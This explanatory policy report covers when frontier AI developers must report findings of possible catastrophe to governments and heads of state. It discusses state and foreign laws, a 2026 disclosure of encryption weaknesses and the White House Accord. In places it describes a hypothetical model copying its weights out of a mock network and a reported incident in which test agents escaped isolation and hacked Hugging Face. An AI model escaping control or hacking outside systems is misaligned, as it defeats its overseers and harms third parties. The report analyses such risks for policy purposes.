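# When AI developers must tell heads of government about low-probability catastrophic findings

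## What developers might have to report, and how it could reach a head of government

Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for severe dangers before release. Some results point to a danger that is probably not real but could kill many people if it is. Governments, companies and their critics disagree about when and how a company with such a result should tell a president or prime minister, and whether the law should require it to.

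### How developers test frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Legislators need a measurable threshold, so they use the amount of computing power that goes into training. California's frontier AI law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting the original training run and any later training that modifies the model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). South Korea's science ministry chose the same number for systems subject to extra safety duties, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A company that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer.

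Before release, the developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, give the model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, solving laboratory problems with pathogens or getting out of a closed computer environment. They also try to provoke bad behaviour, which is called adversarial testing. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires this testing for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The developer then compares the results with its safety framework, which is its published rules for testing models and for responding when a model reaches a limit.

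In California those limits concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

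A clean test result does not rule such things out. If a model makes no attempt to escape in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a model that performed a million similar tasks a day would make about 3,000 attempts daily. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use, and often it does not. Testers build mock networks and switch off safeguards to see the model's full capabilities, and they cannot be sure that it will behave the same way in real use.

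Alarming results are also hard to interpret. A model that escapes a mock network may have exploited a flaw that no real network has. A model that passes a written virology exam has shown knowledge, which is only part of what a person needs to make a weapon. More testing reduces the uncertainty but takes time, and the company may already be using the model for its own work. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that frontier developers often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so the danger can begin before the public has access.

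### Findings and incidents

A finding is a test result, calculation or observation that suggests a danger, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An incident is an event that has already happened.

An unreleased model in a simulated company network might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside server in 3 of 1,000 runs. Because the server is fake and the weights never leave the company, this would be a finding rather than an incident. OpenAI had an incident in July 2026. According to Narayan, the company was measuring the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards off. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

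That break-in began inside a test, so where something happens does not distinguish the two. A better check is whether the event can be dated. California's reporting form calls for a date, a short description of what happened and the reasons it qualifies, so the form is poorly suited to reporting a worrying pattern in test data.

The distinction matters legally because most reporting duties apply to incidents. While California's law was being passed, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable event to those that result in harm (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The final text also excludes deception by a model when the developer elicited it with a test designed to do so. The three runs in the example would not count as an incident in California, but a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk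 from internal use, normally every three months.

A number attached to a finding can be a measured frequency or a degree of belief. "Three in 1,000" is a measured frequency, and another team could repeat the count. "There is a 2 percent chance that this model could escape our control" is a degree of belief. It combines the count with guesses about how closely the simulation matches reality, how good the company's defences are and what the model would do once outside. Two careful researchers could agree on the count and still arrive at 0.1 percent and 10 percent. A prime minister who hears "three in a thousand" may well mistake it for the chance of catastrophe.

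### The route from researcher to leader

Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority. A warning about an AI model would typically start with a researcher, go to the company's leadership, then to a government agency, then to an adviser, and only then to the head of government. It can stop at every one of these points:

- The researcher may blame a faulty test and never write the result up.
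- The company's leaders may decide that they can fix the problem themselves and that a report would only bring regulators and bad press.
- Officials at the agency may file the report, because the law allows them to pass it on but does not oblige them to.
- The adviser may give the leader's scarce half-hour to a danger that looks more certain.
- The head of government may listen, find the warning too vague to act on and turn to the next item.

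A warning can fail to reach the leader even if everyone in this sequence acts in good faith. The agency and the adviser are intermediaries, who decide whether the leader sees a warning and in what form. They may reduce a page of caveats to the word "unlikely".

Large companies can skip much of this. On 29 September 2026, executives of six of them signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, with President Trump, so they can presumably get a message to his staff. The accord does not make use of that access. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks them and an outside auditor. The team and the auditor report to an independent committee of the company's board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that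 it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

### Informing, advising and asking for a decision

People often confuse three things a company can do when it reaches a head of government. It informs the leader if it says that the model copied itself in 3 of 1,000 simulated runs and that the company's staff put the chance of a real escape at 2 percent. It advises the leader if it adds that the government should have other developers run the same test. It asks for a decision if it requests an answer by Friday on whether it may continue training the model.

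A leader who is only given information doesn't have to act on it, though it may be awkward later to have known. Advice can reflect the company's interests. A developer that recommends a pause for the whole industry may be right, but it may also be protecting its lead, so a sensible leader will want a second opinion. A request for a decision only works if the leader has the legal power to grant or refuse it, and it shifts some of the blame to the government if the decision turns out badly.

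A duty to report ordinarily requires only information, not recommendations. California, for example, does not require an incident report to include a recommendation. The EU AI Act goes slightly further by requiring developers to send the authorities "possible corrective measures" along with the facts of a serious incident.

### The four parts of a reporting rule, and four views of what it should contain

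A reporting rule has to specify what starts the duty to report (the trigger), who gets the report (the recipient), how soon it is due (the deadline), and what shields the person who reports from retaliation (the protection).

New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to report what it calls critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). A developer must report once it has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, even if it is not certain. A belief that one might occur does not trigger the requirement. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

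California offers the clearer example of protection for employees who report dangers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes protections for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with authority to investigate it. The definition of covered employees excludes an engineer in another department who discovers the same danger. It also excludes contractors, who were removed while the bill was still before the legislature.

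Four views compete over how to fill in these parts.

Some people think developers should decide for themselves when to report a finding and to whom, with no law requiring them to report it. Trump's remark that AI firms should police themselves fits this view. This approach leaves the judgment to the people who understand the evidence best, but they also have the most to lose from disclosing it.

Others want the law to require reports of defined incidents, roughly as American states have begun to do. Legislators list the incidents, name an agency and set a deadline in hours or days. Companies can usually tell whether such a duty applies to them, and regulators can usually tell whether a company has broken it. But a law of this kind doesn't require companies to report dangers that have not yet caused an incident.

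A more demanding proposal would require companies to report the finding itself, before any harm occurs. Its supporters then have to set a threshold of probability, severity or both above which a company must report. A low threshold will give leaders many false alarms, but with a high one the duty may begin too late to help.

The remaining view mainly concerns who should be told. Its supporters think that telling the executive in private is not enough, because a leader who alone knows of a danger can ignore or conceal it. They want others, such as the legislature or the public, to be told as well. This view is compatible with either of the two that rely on law.

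### Whom the AI laws name

When the AI laws of California, New York, Illinois, the European Union, South Korea or Japan require a developer to report, the report goes to an agency, a ministry or a law officer. None of these laws names a head of government as the recipient.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted frontier AI laws that require incident reporting. Only California's is in force, and it requires developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's reporting requirement begins on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, and once it takes effect, developers will report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

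In the European Union, reports of serious incidents go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. South Korea's law has been in force since 22 January 2026, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). As summarised in Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, it requires operators of systems above the computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Because the minister receives these results as well as reports of accidents, a worrying finding could in principle reach a cabinet member before anything had gone wrong, though much depends on how much detail the ministry demands.

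Japan comes closest to naming its leader. According to an outline of its 2025 AI law from Japan's Cabinet Office, the prime minister chairs an AI Strategic Headquarters made up of all the cabinet ministers, which can request cooperation from relevant bodies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* calls the law's approach to enforcement cooperative. But the power to request cooperation does not itself require developers to report what they find, and it helps only when someone in government already suspects there is something to ask about.

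In the United States, a report made under state law can reach the president only if state officials choose to forward it. According to AGORA's copy of California's law, the state's Office of Emergency Services or attorney general "may" send an incident report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office will have similar discretion. From 2027, California's governor will also receive a yearly summary, but it will anonymise and combine the reports, so it will be of little use for a single urgent warning. A company that wants the president to know quickly has to approach the federal government itself, as two companies did in 2026 over weaknesses in encryption.

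## How two companies reported weaknesses in encryption to the US government in 2026

In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and have since consulted officials on "what to disclose and when". They have not disclosed which algorithms are affected, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Nobody has reported an attack that used the weaknesses.

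### What a weakness in encryption would mean

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Most of the internet uses public-key cryptography to let two computers that have never been in contact agree on a key over an open line. Each side publishes one number and keeps a related number secret. The security depends on a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the two main families, a computer can multiply two prime numbers of about 300 digits each in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in any useful time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other family, relies on a different hard calculation.

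Digital signatures use the same mathematics. They let a browser check that it has reached the real bank and a phone check that an update came from the manufacturer. Someone who could do the hard calculation could read intercepted messages and forge these signatures.

A mathematical weakness is a shortcut that lets an attacker do the hard direction of the calculation in fewer steps, and its importance depends on how much work it saves. Designers often aim for systems that would take an attacker about 2^128 steps to break. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need roughly 11 trillion years to do that. If a shortcut reduced the work to 2^100 steps, the same machine would still need about 40,000 years, so the discovery would interest cryptographers but not yet endanger users. At 2^80 steps, the machine would need about two weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI have published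 no figures of this kind, so outsiders cannot tell how much work their findings would save an attacker. The main uncertainty is whether somebody can improve the shortcut.

Delay does harm even while no attack exists. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's main code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. New encryption protects only what people send after they install it, so it can't protect a diplomatic cable that someone recorded last year.

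The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) describes an existing family of replacement algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could quickly solve the mathematical problems that the older algorithms rely on. *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the technology industry long expected quantum computers to be what broke public-key cryptography, but that security experts say AI might now expose weaknesses earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the new standards, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses the two companies found.

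That same week, on 30 November, Anthropic also announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, which use structures called lattices. Sabin reports that, according to independent cryptographers, the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. The companies say the published lattice papers are unrelated to the weaknesses they reported privately, which affect systems in use today rather than their post-quantum replacements.

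### From private talks to a public warning

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began private talks over the summer with two government bodies. One was the NSA, and the other was the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI models, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The companies said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

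VandeHei describes three companies and a worrying rate of progress, whereas the joint statement comes from two companies and concerns specific weaknesses. He may be describing the same disclosures or a wider conversation that included them.

The administration then asked the companies to pause this research. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them did. But *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Google's work largely stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Reuters also cites a New York Times report of 3 December that the NSA was behind the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

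If the October date is right, the NSA knew about Anthropic's research by then, but the date does not show when either company found its weakness or how long it waited to report it. "Promptly" could mean two days or two months, and outsiders cannot check without the discovery dates. The companies may have good reason to withhold those dates, since they could help a rival work out which generation of model was capable of the discovery.

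Secrecy may not delay others for long, though. Two companies reached results of this kind separately and within months of each other, so a third could presumably do the same. The companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also worried that China might steal the work and build on it.

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker and allow time for a repair before they publish. No single maker can repair a flaw in the mathematics of a widely used algorithm. Thousands of organisations have to replace the algorithm, so it makes sense to first tell a government that sets standards and can address them all at once. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it has a reason to keep quiet about a weakness it could exploit. Nobody has reported that this influenced its handling of the findings.

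The weaknesses were also easier for the companies to report than some other findings would be. They were in mathematics that other people had devised and everyone uses, so the companies could present their discovery as a service to defenders. A company whose own model had tried to escape would be reporting a defect in its own product. The discovery was also easier to verify, because cryptographers can check a mathematical argument, and British officials soon confirmed that it was valid. Officials could not check a researcher's guess of a 2 percent chance of loss of control in the same way.

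### The two government statements of 2 December

On 2 December the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and that these, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

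In a second statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office acknowledged the discoveries but found no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

The NSA's statement and the three agencies' statement are compatible. A threat can be significant without being immediate, and the NSA was including the threat from quantum computers as well as the new discoveries. The three agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, so there could still be a narrow threat now or a broad one later. The NSA was also writing for people who protect information that must stay secret for decades. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*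 (Otto, 2026) reports that these people already faced a 1 January deadline under the agency's existing rules.

Few readers will have read the wording that carefully, and those who did would not have learned what they most needed to know, because the passages the press quoted give no probability and no date by which an attack might become practical. The head of a hospital's IT department could have read both statements and still not known whether to act that week or that year.

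Others with inside knowledge were not much more specific. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that he could not yet give all the details. His advice, which Tsai also quotes, was to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The NSA separately briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

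Coverage soon omitted the NSA's qualifications. The Rupture Brief quoted the phrase about a significant threat without the part about quantum computing. The headline of Tangermann's (2026) article, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, goes well beyond anything in the notice, and he acknowledges in the article that no company had announced such a breakthrough.

### The market reaction and the statements of 5 December

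Late on 2 December, eight large technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the two that had made the discoveries, backed the government's call to switch "as soon as possible". This did not reassure investors. Bitcoin fell by more than a quarter, from about $59,600 at the close on 1 December to about $43,200 by the afternoon of 5 December, according to the prices in The Rupture Brief. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

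The notice was probably not the only cause of the sell-off. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours in the preceding days that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. Still, bitcoin was an obvious thing to sell because its signatures rely on elliptic curves, and nobody in authority would say whether those were affected.

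The companies and the administration tried again on 5 December with coordinated statements. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government's warning referred to their discoveries and said there was no immediate threat to the public. A US official told Caputo and colleagues that bank accounts were not being drained and that people did not need to hoard food. Bitcoin rose by about $1,400 within three minutes of the companies' statement but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

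The companies' timetable may be more informative than their reassurances. In March Google had recommended that organisations complete the switch by 2029, a year earlier than most people intended. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had previously planned, and to move critical systems before then. They know the details and would have little reason to hurry like this if they thought the danger remote, though they may also want to be seen following the advice they give to others.

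The White House shared the companies' statement on X, along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton chairs the SI Force, the administration's task force on AI. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) He wrote that it was critical for the companies to "act responsibly", as they had committed to in the White House Accord, and that their cooperation with the government was essential to national security.

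As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton oversees the NSA and is by law the president's principal adviser on intelligence. A company that reports to the NSA is therefore two steps from the president. Trump also chose Clayton to lead the task force, and VandeHei believes that the NSA's work on AI "almost certainly played a role" in that choice. This is VandeHei's own judgement about the NSA's AI work in general, and it does not show that Trump knew of the encryption findings when he chose Clayton.

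### Who knew, and by when

Published accounts support the following.

| Recipient | What is public |
|---|---|
| NSA and CAISI | Talks began in summer 2026, according to VandeHei. The companies confirm that they reported to "the US government" but give no agency or date. |
| White House cyber office | It knew by 2 December, when it joined the NSA and CISA in their statement. |
| Cloudflare | Its chief executive had received a briefing by 3 December. He did not say who gave it. |
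| UK National Cyber Security Centre | It knew by 3 December, and the NSA had briefed it. |
| Jay Clayton | He knew by 5 December, when he issued his statement. |
| President Trump | The companies do not mention a briefing for him in their statement. VandeHei, Caputo and colleagues and the Reuters story in Geo News do not report one. |

Most of these are the latest possible dates, and the recipients may have known much earlier. The finding had reached the White House by 2 December, because its cyber office signed a statement about it. It is not known whether or how Trump himself learned of it. He could have received a full briefing in the summer or heard about it on the news.

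It is also unclear who decided that the companies should stop. VandeHei attributes the request to the Trump administration, and Reuters to the NSA. A president might expect to decide whether to ask three of the country's leading AI companies to halt a line of research, or at least to hear about it. If the NSA acted alone, an intermediary made the most consequential decision in the case.

### Whether any law required the reports

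The companies cite no legal duty to report in their statement, and probably no AI law imposed one. California's law, the only state law on frontier AI then in force, requires reports of critical safety incidents, but the discoveries do not resemble any of the kinds it lists. No one was hurt, no model weights were stolen and no developer lost control of a model.

The quarterly risk summaries that large developers send to California come closer to covering the research, but the state counts a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human supervision. If a human criminal learned the shortcut and used it to empty bank accounts, the damage could exceed US$1 billion and still fall outside the definition. Anthropic or OpenAI may have mentioned the research in a summary anyway, but the summaries are not public.

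The reporting duties in New York and Illinois have not begun, and they too cover incidents. The EU requires reports of serious incidents, which it defines by harm that has already happened. South Korea's requirement to submit the results of risk assessments is broader and might cover a finding like this one, but it probably does not apply to a model that a company has only tested in-house in the United States. The two companies therefore seem to have reported voluntarily.

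The companies' reports may not have been entirely voluntary. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. These claims deserve some caution because he identifies no model, source or legal authority. If he is right, a company has a strong reason to report a dangerous discovery to the NSA even where no law requires it, because withholding it could anger an agency able to delay the company's next product.

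According to the Reuters story in Geo News, the NSA is considering a requirement that it get a first look at any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking work. It has also proposed government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic research, and limits on commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses. The agency has shared these ideas with the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

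A first-look rule would require developers to report findings on one subject before any harm occurred. They would report to an intelligence agency, which would then decide what to tell the president. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast on 6 December that encryption was a special case and that the government should decide "who sees what when".

Others think the approach will backfire. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said the existing pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The other said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified. Researchers who expect that to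 happen have a reason to hesitate before telling the government anything.

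## The view that developers should decide for themselves when to tell

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses in encryption, although probably no AI law required them to. This is the best example to date for people who would leave such decisions to developers.

The most prominent supporter of this view is President Trump, who praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" after signing the White House Accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). His AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the same event that safety and innovation do not conflict. The view also has some support outside government and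 industry, including from the libertarian Cato Institute, which published *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026). It called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though one that left questions open.

They were all talking about AI safety in general rather than about warnings to a president, but most of their reasons carry over.

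### Why supporters trust developers to judge

Developers understand the evidence best. Trump made a similar point when he said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If a model copies itself out of a mock network in 3 of 1,000 runs, the people who built the network can find out within days whether the flaw the model used exists anywhere else. An official who received the raw result would have to ask them for that information.

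Developers may also talk to governments earlier and more frankly if they are trusted to decide when to tell than if the law compels them. A researcher with an incomplete result is more likely to call someone she knows at an agency if the call can't be used as evidence against her employer. Once the law requires a report, lawyers will want to draft it, and they have good reason to wait for firm facts and include only what the law requires.

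Informal channels of this kind exist. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has voluntary agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and has renegotiated older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. According to Farrell's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has said that his company and Anthropic already share information with the centre and have a close relationship with it, but he did not say whether they share bad news early.

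A duty to report findings could discourage companies from looking for them. Suppose a test costs US$1 million and has a 5 percent chance of exposing a serious flaw. Catching the flaw early would save the company US$100 million, so the expected saving is US$5 million and the test is worth running. Now suppose the company must report any flaw it finds, and the resulting scrutiny and delay would cost it US$90 million. Finding the flaw is then worth only US$10 million, and the expected saving falls to US$500,000, half the price of the test. A company that cared only about money would skip the test, and the government would learn less than it would without the duty.

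Lawmakers can change these incentives. They can require testing as well as reporting, as the EU does with adversarial testing, although a company can still run a required test half-heartedly. They can also make reporting less harmful to a company by keeping reports confidential and not automatically halting its work. Companies also have their own reasons to test, since a flaw they miss may later embarrass them or lead to a lawsuit.

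The argument also applies to voluntary reporting. If researchers expect a friendly call to the NSA to lead to a pause, as reportedly happened with work on cryptography, they have the same reason not to test. The expected consequences of reporting discourage testing, and a legal duty is only one source of those consequences.

The remaining argument is that fixed rules quickly become outdated. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, according to Duball. He seems to have a point, because the encryption findings resemble none of the incidents that California's legislators listed in 2025. But this is mainly an argument against narrow lists. A duty to report any result that a company's own safety staff considered a serious danger to the public would stay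 relevant much longer, though companies would find it harder to know when it applied.

### What the White House Accord asks of companies

The accord is the fullest expression of this view so far. Its signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes most of the text. It sets out four layers of oversight:

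1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
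4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The staff who run the controls would therefore report a worrying result up to the board, and no further. None of the layers includes a public official or requires the government to review a model, so a company could follow the accord faithfully without telling the president anything.

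The accord also states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out, and nobody announced an enforcement mechanism alongside it. Mascellino paraphrases it as saying that companies "should" establish the four layers. Free Press Journal writes that it "mandates" them, which is too strong for a text without a penalty.

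Trump promised a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The SI Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, seems to have taken on that job. It adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). It can ask the companies about their progress, but the accord gives it no way to punish a company that does nothing.

The accord originally had no dates either, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The pledge about boards is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have an independent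 board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance (White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). All these commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

In its statement on the meeting, the White House also repeated that the encryption discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". So the officials and executives knew about a real finding when they chose these milestones, but none of the milestones concerns how a company should report the next one.

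### The June executive order and its unpublished framework

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gives the government a chance to examine some models for itself. It followed several changes of direction. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts that on his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had placed requirements on AI developers. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical version of the new order in late May 2026, days before Trump signed it.

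The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The government first develops a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order explicitly does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

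The 30-day limit was a compromise. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The order gives the government access for at most 30 days, ending when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) instead describes access "at least 30 days" before a model reaches the public.

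This arrangement leaves a large gap in the reporting of findings. Participating developers hand over a model, but the order does not ask for their own test results. Officials would have to discover on their own, within 30 days, a danger that the company's staff may have known about for months. The assessments that the order mentions sharing are the government's, and they go to the developers.

The review also comes late. Officials told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible rather than early versions, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). If a model became dangerous while its developer was using it internally, the government might not see it until long afterwards. The classified tests concern hacking, so they could also miss biological dangers.

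The order does create a place to send findings, a clearinghouse led by the Treasury where companies and agencies can voluntarily share the software vulnerabilities they discover and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse suits a bug in a banking program but not evidence that a model might escape.

The administration presented the finished framework to leading companies on 4 August and does not plan to publish it. Nolan's sources say it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either of the last two terms. Publishing a threshold would show adversaries what the NSA can measure and what worries it, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a company has done what it agreed to do. According to SiliconANGLE, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the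 secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by rules that are both secret and voluntary.

### Promises in safety frameworks

Companies were making voluntary promises before Trump returned to office. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also agreed to consider outside evaluations as appropriate, including any by their home governments.

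Developers make more detailed promises in their safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluator METR, found that the frameworks typically include internal and external oversight and regular revision of the framework. METR describes both as "intentions". The frameworks otherwise vary a good deal. xAI's, for instance, relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Nvidia's puts more weight on the risks of particular fields of use.

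The value of a promise to inform the government depends on what triggers it and how firmly it is worded. A company that undertakes to notify a named agency within a week of a model crossing a stated limit has little room to wait, whereas one that only aims to share relevant information with the authorities where appropriate can keep its promise without telling them anything.

Even the firm version has weak points. The developer runs the tests that determine whether the model has crossed the limit, and it can change the limit at the next revision. The promise also doesn't cover results below the limit, and a 2 percent chance of catastrophe will often be below it. The developer's staff may then honestly conclude that the model has not crossed the limit, and they will not tell the government about the risk.

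### Whether a promise survives when it becomes expensive

One objection is that a company can drop a voluntary promise when keeping it would be most expensive. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least US$30 billion from private investors in September at a valuation of about US$1.4 trillion. If a warning leaked and lowered that valuation by 1 percent, the company's owners would lose US$14 billion. Few executives would find it easy to send a warning about a result that was probably harmless.

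On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, a voluntary system that relied on those executives to warn the White House would not have helped.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that companies do sometimes put safety ahead of money. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The accord also leaves open the possibility of compulsion, since it includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". A company caught hiding a catastrophic finding would make such laws much more likely, for itself and its rivals, and would also face lawsuits. OpenAI is already defending a class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

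Supporters of this view can add that a legal duty also depends on honesty. A company willing to break its word could also decide that a finding fell just below the legal threshold, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise.

This last reply is the best, but it understates how much a law changes inside a company. An employee who objects to breaking a voluntary promise is arguing about policy, and her managers can overrule her. If the law requires the report, she can tell them that they are about to commit an offence, and the company's lawyers will probably take her side. The threat of future legislation is a weaker deterrent because it works only if somebody finds out that the company broke its promise.

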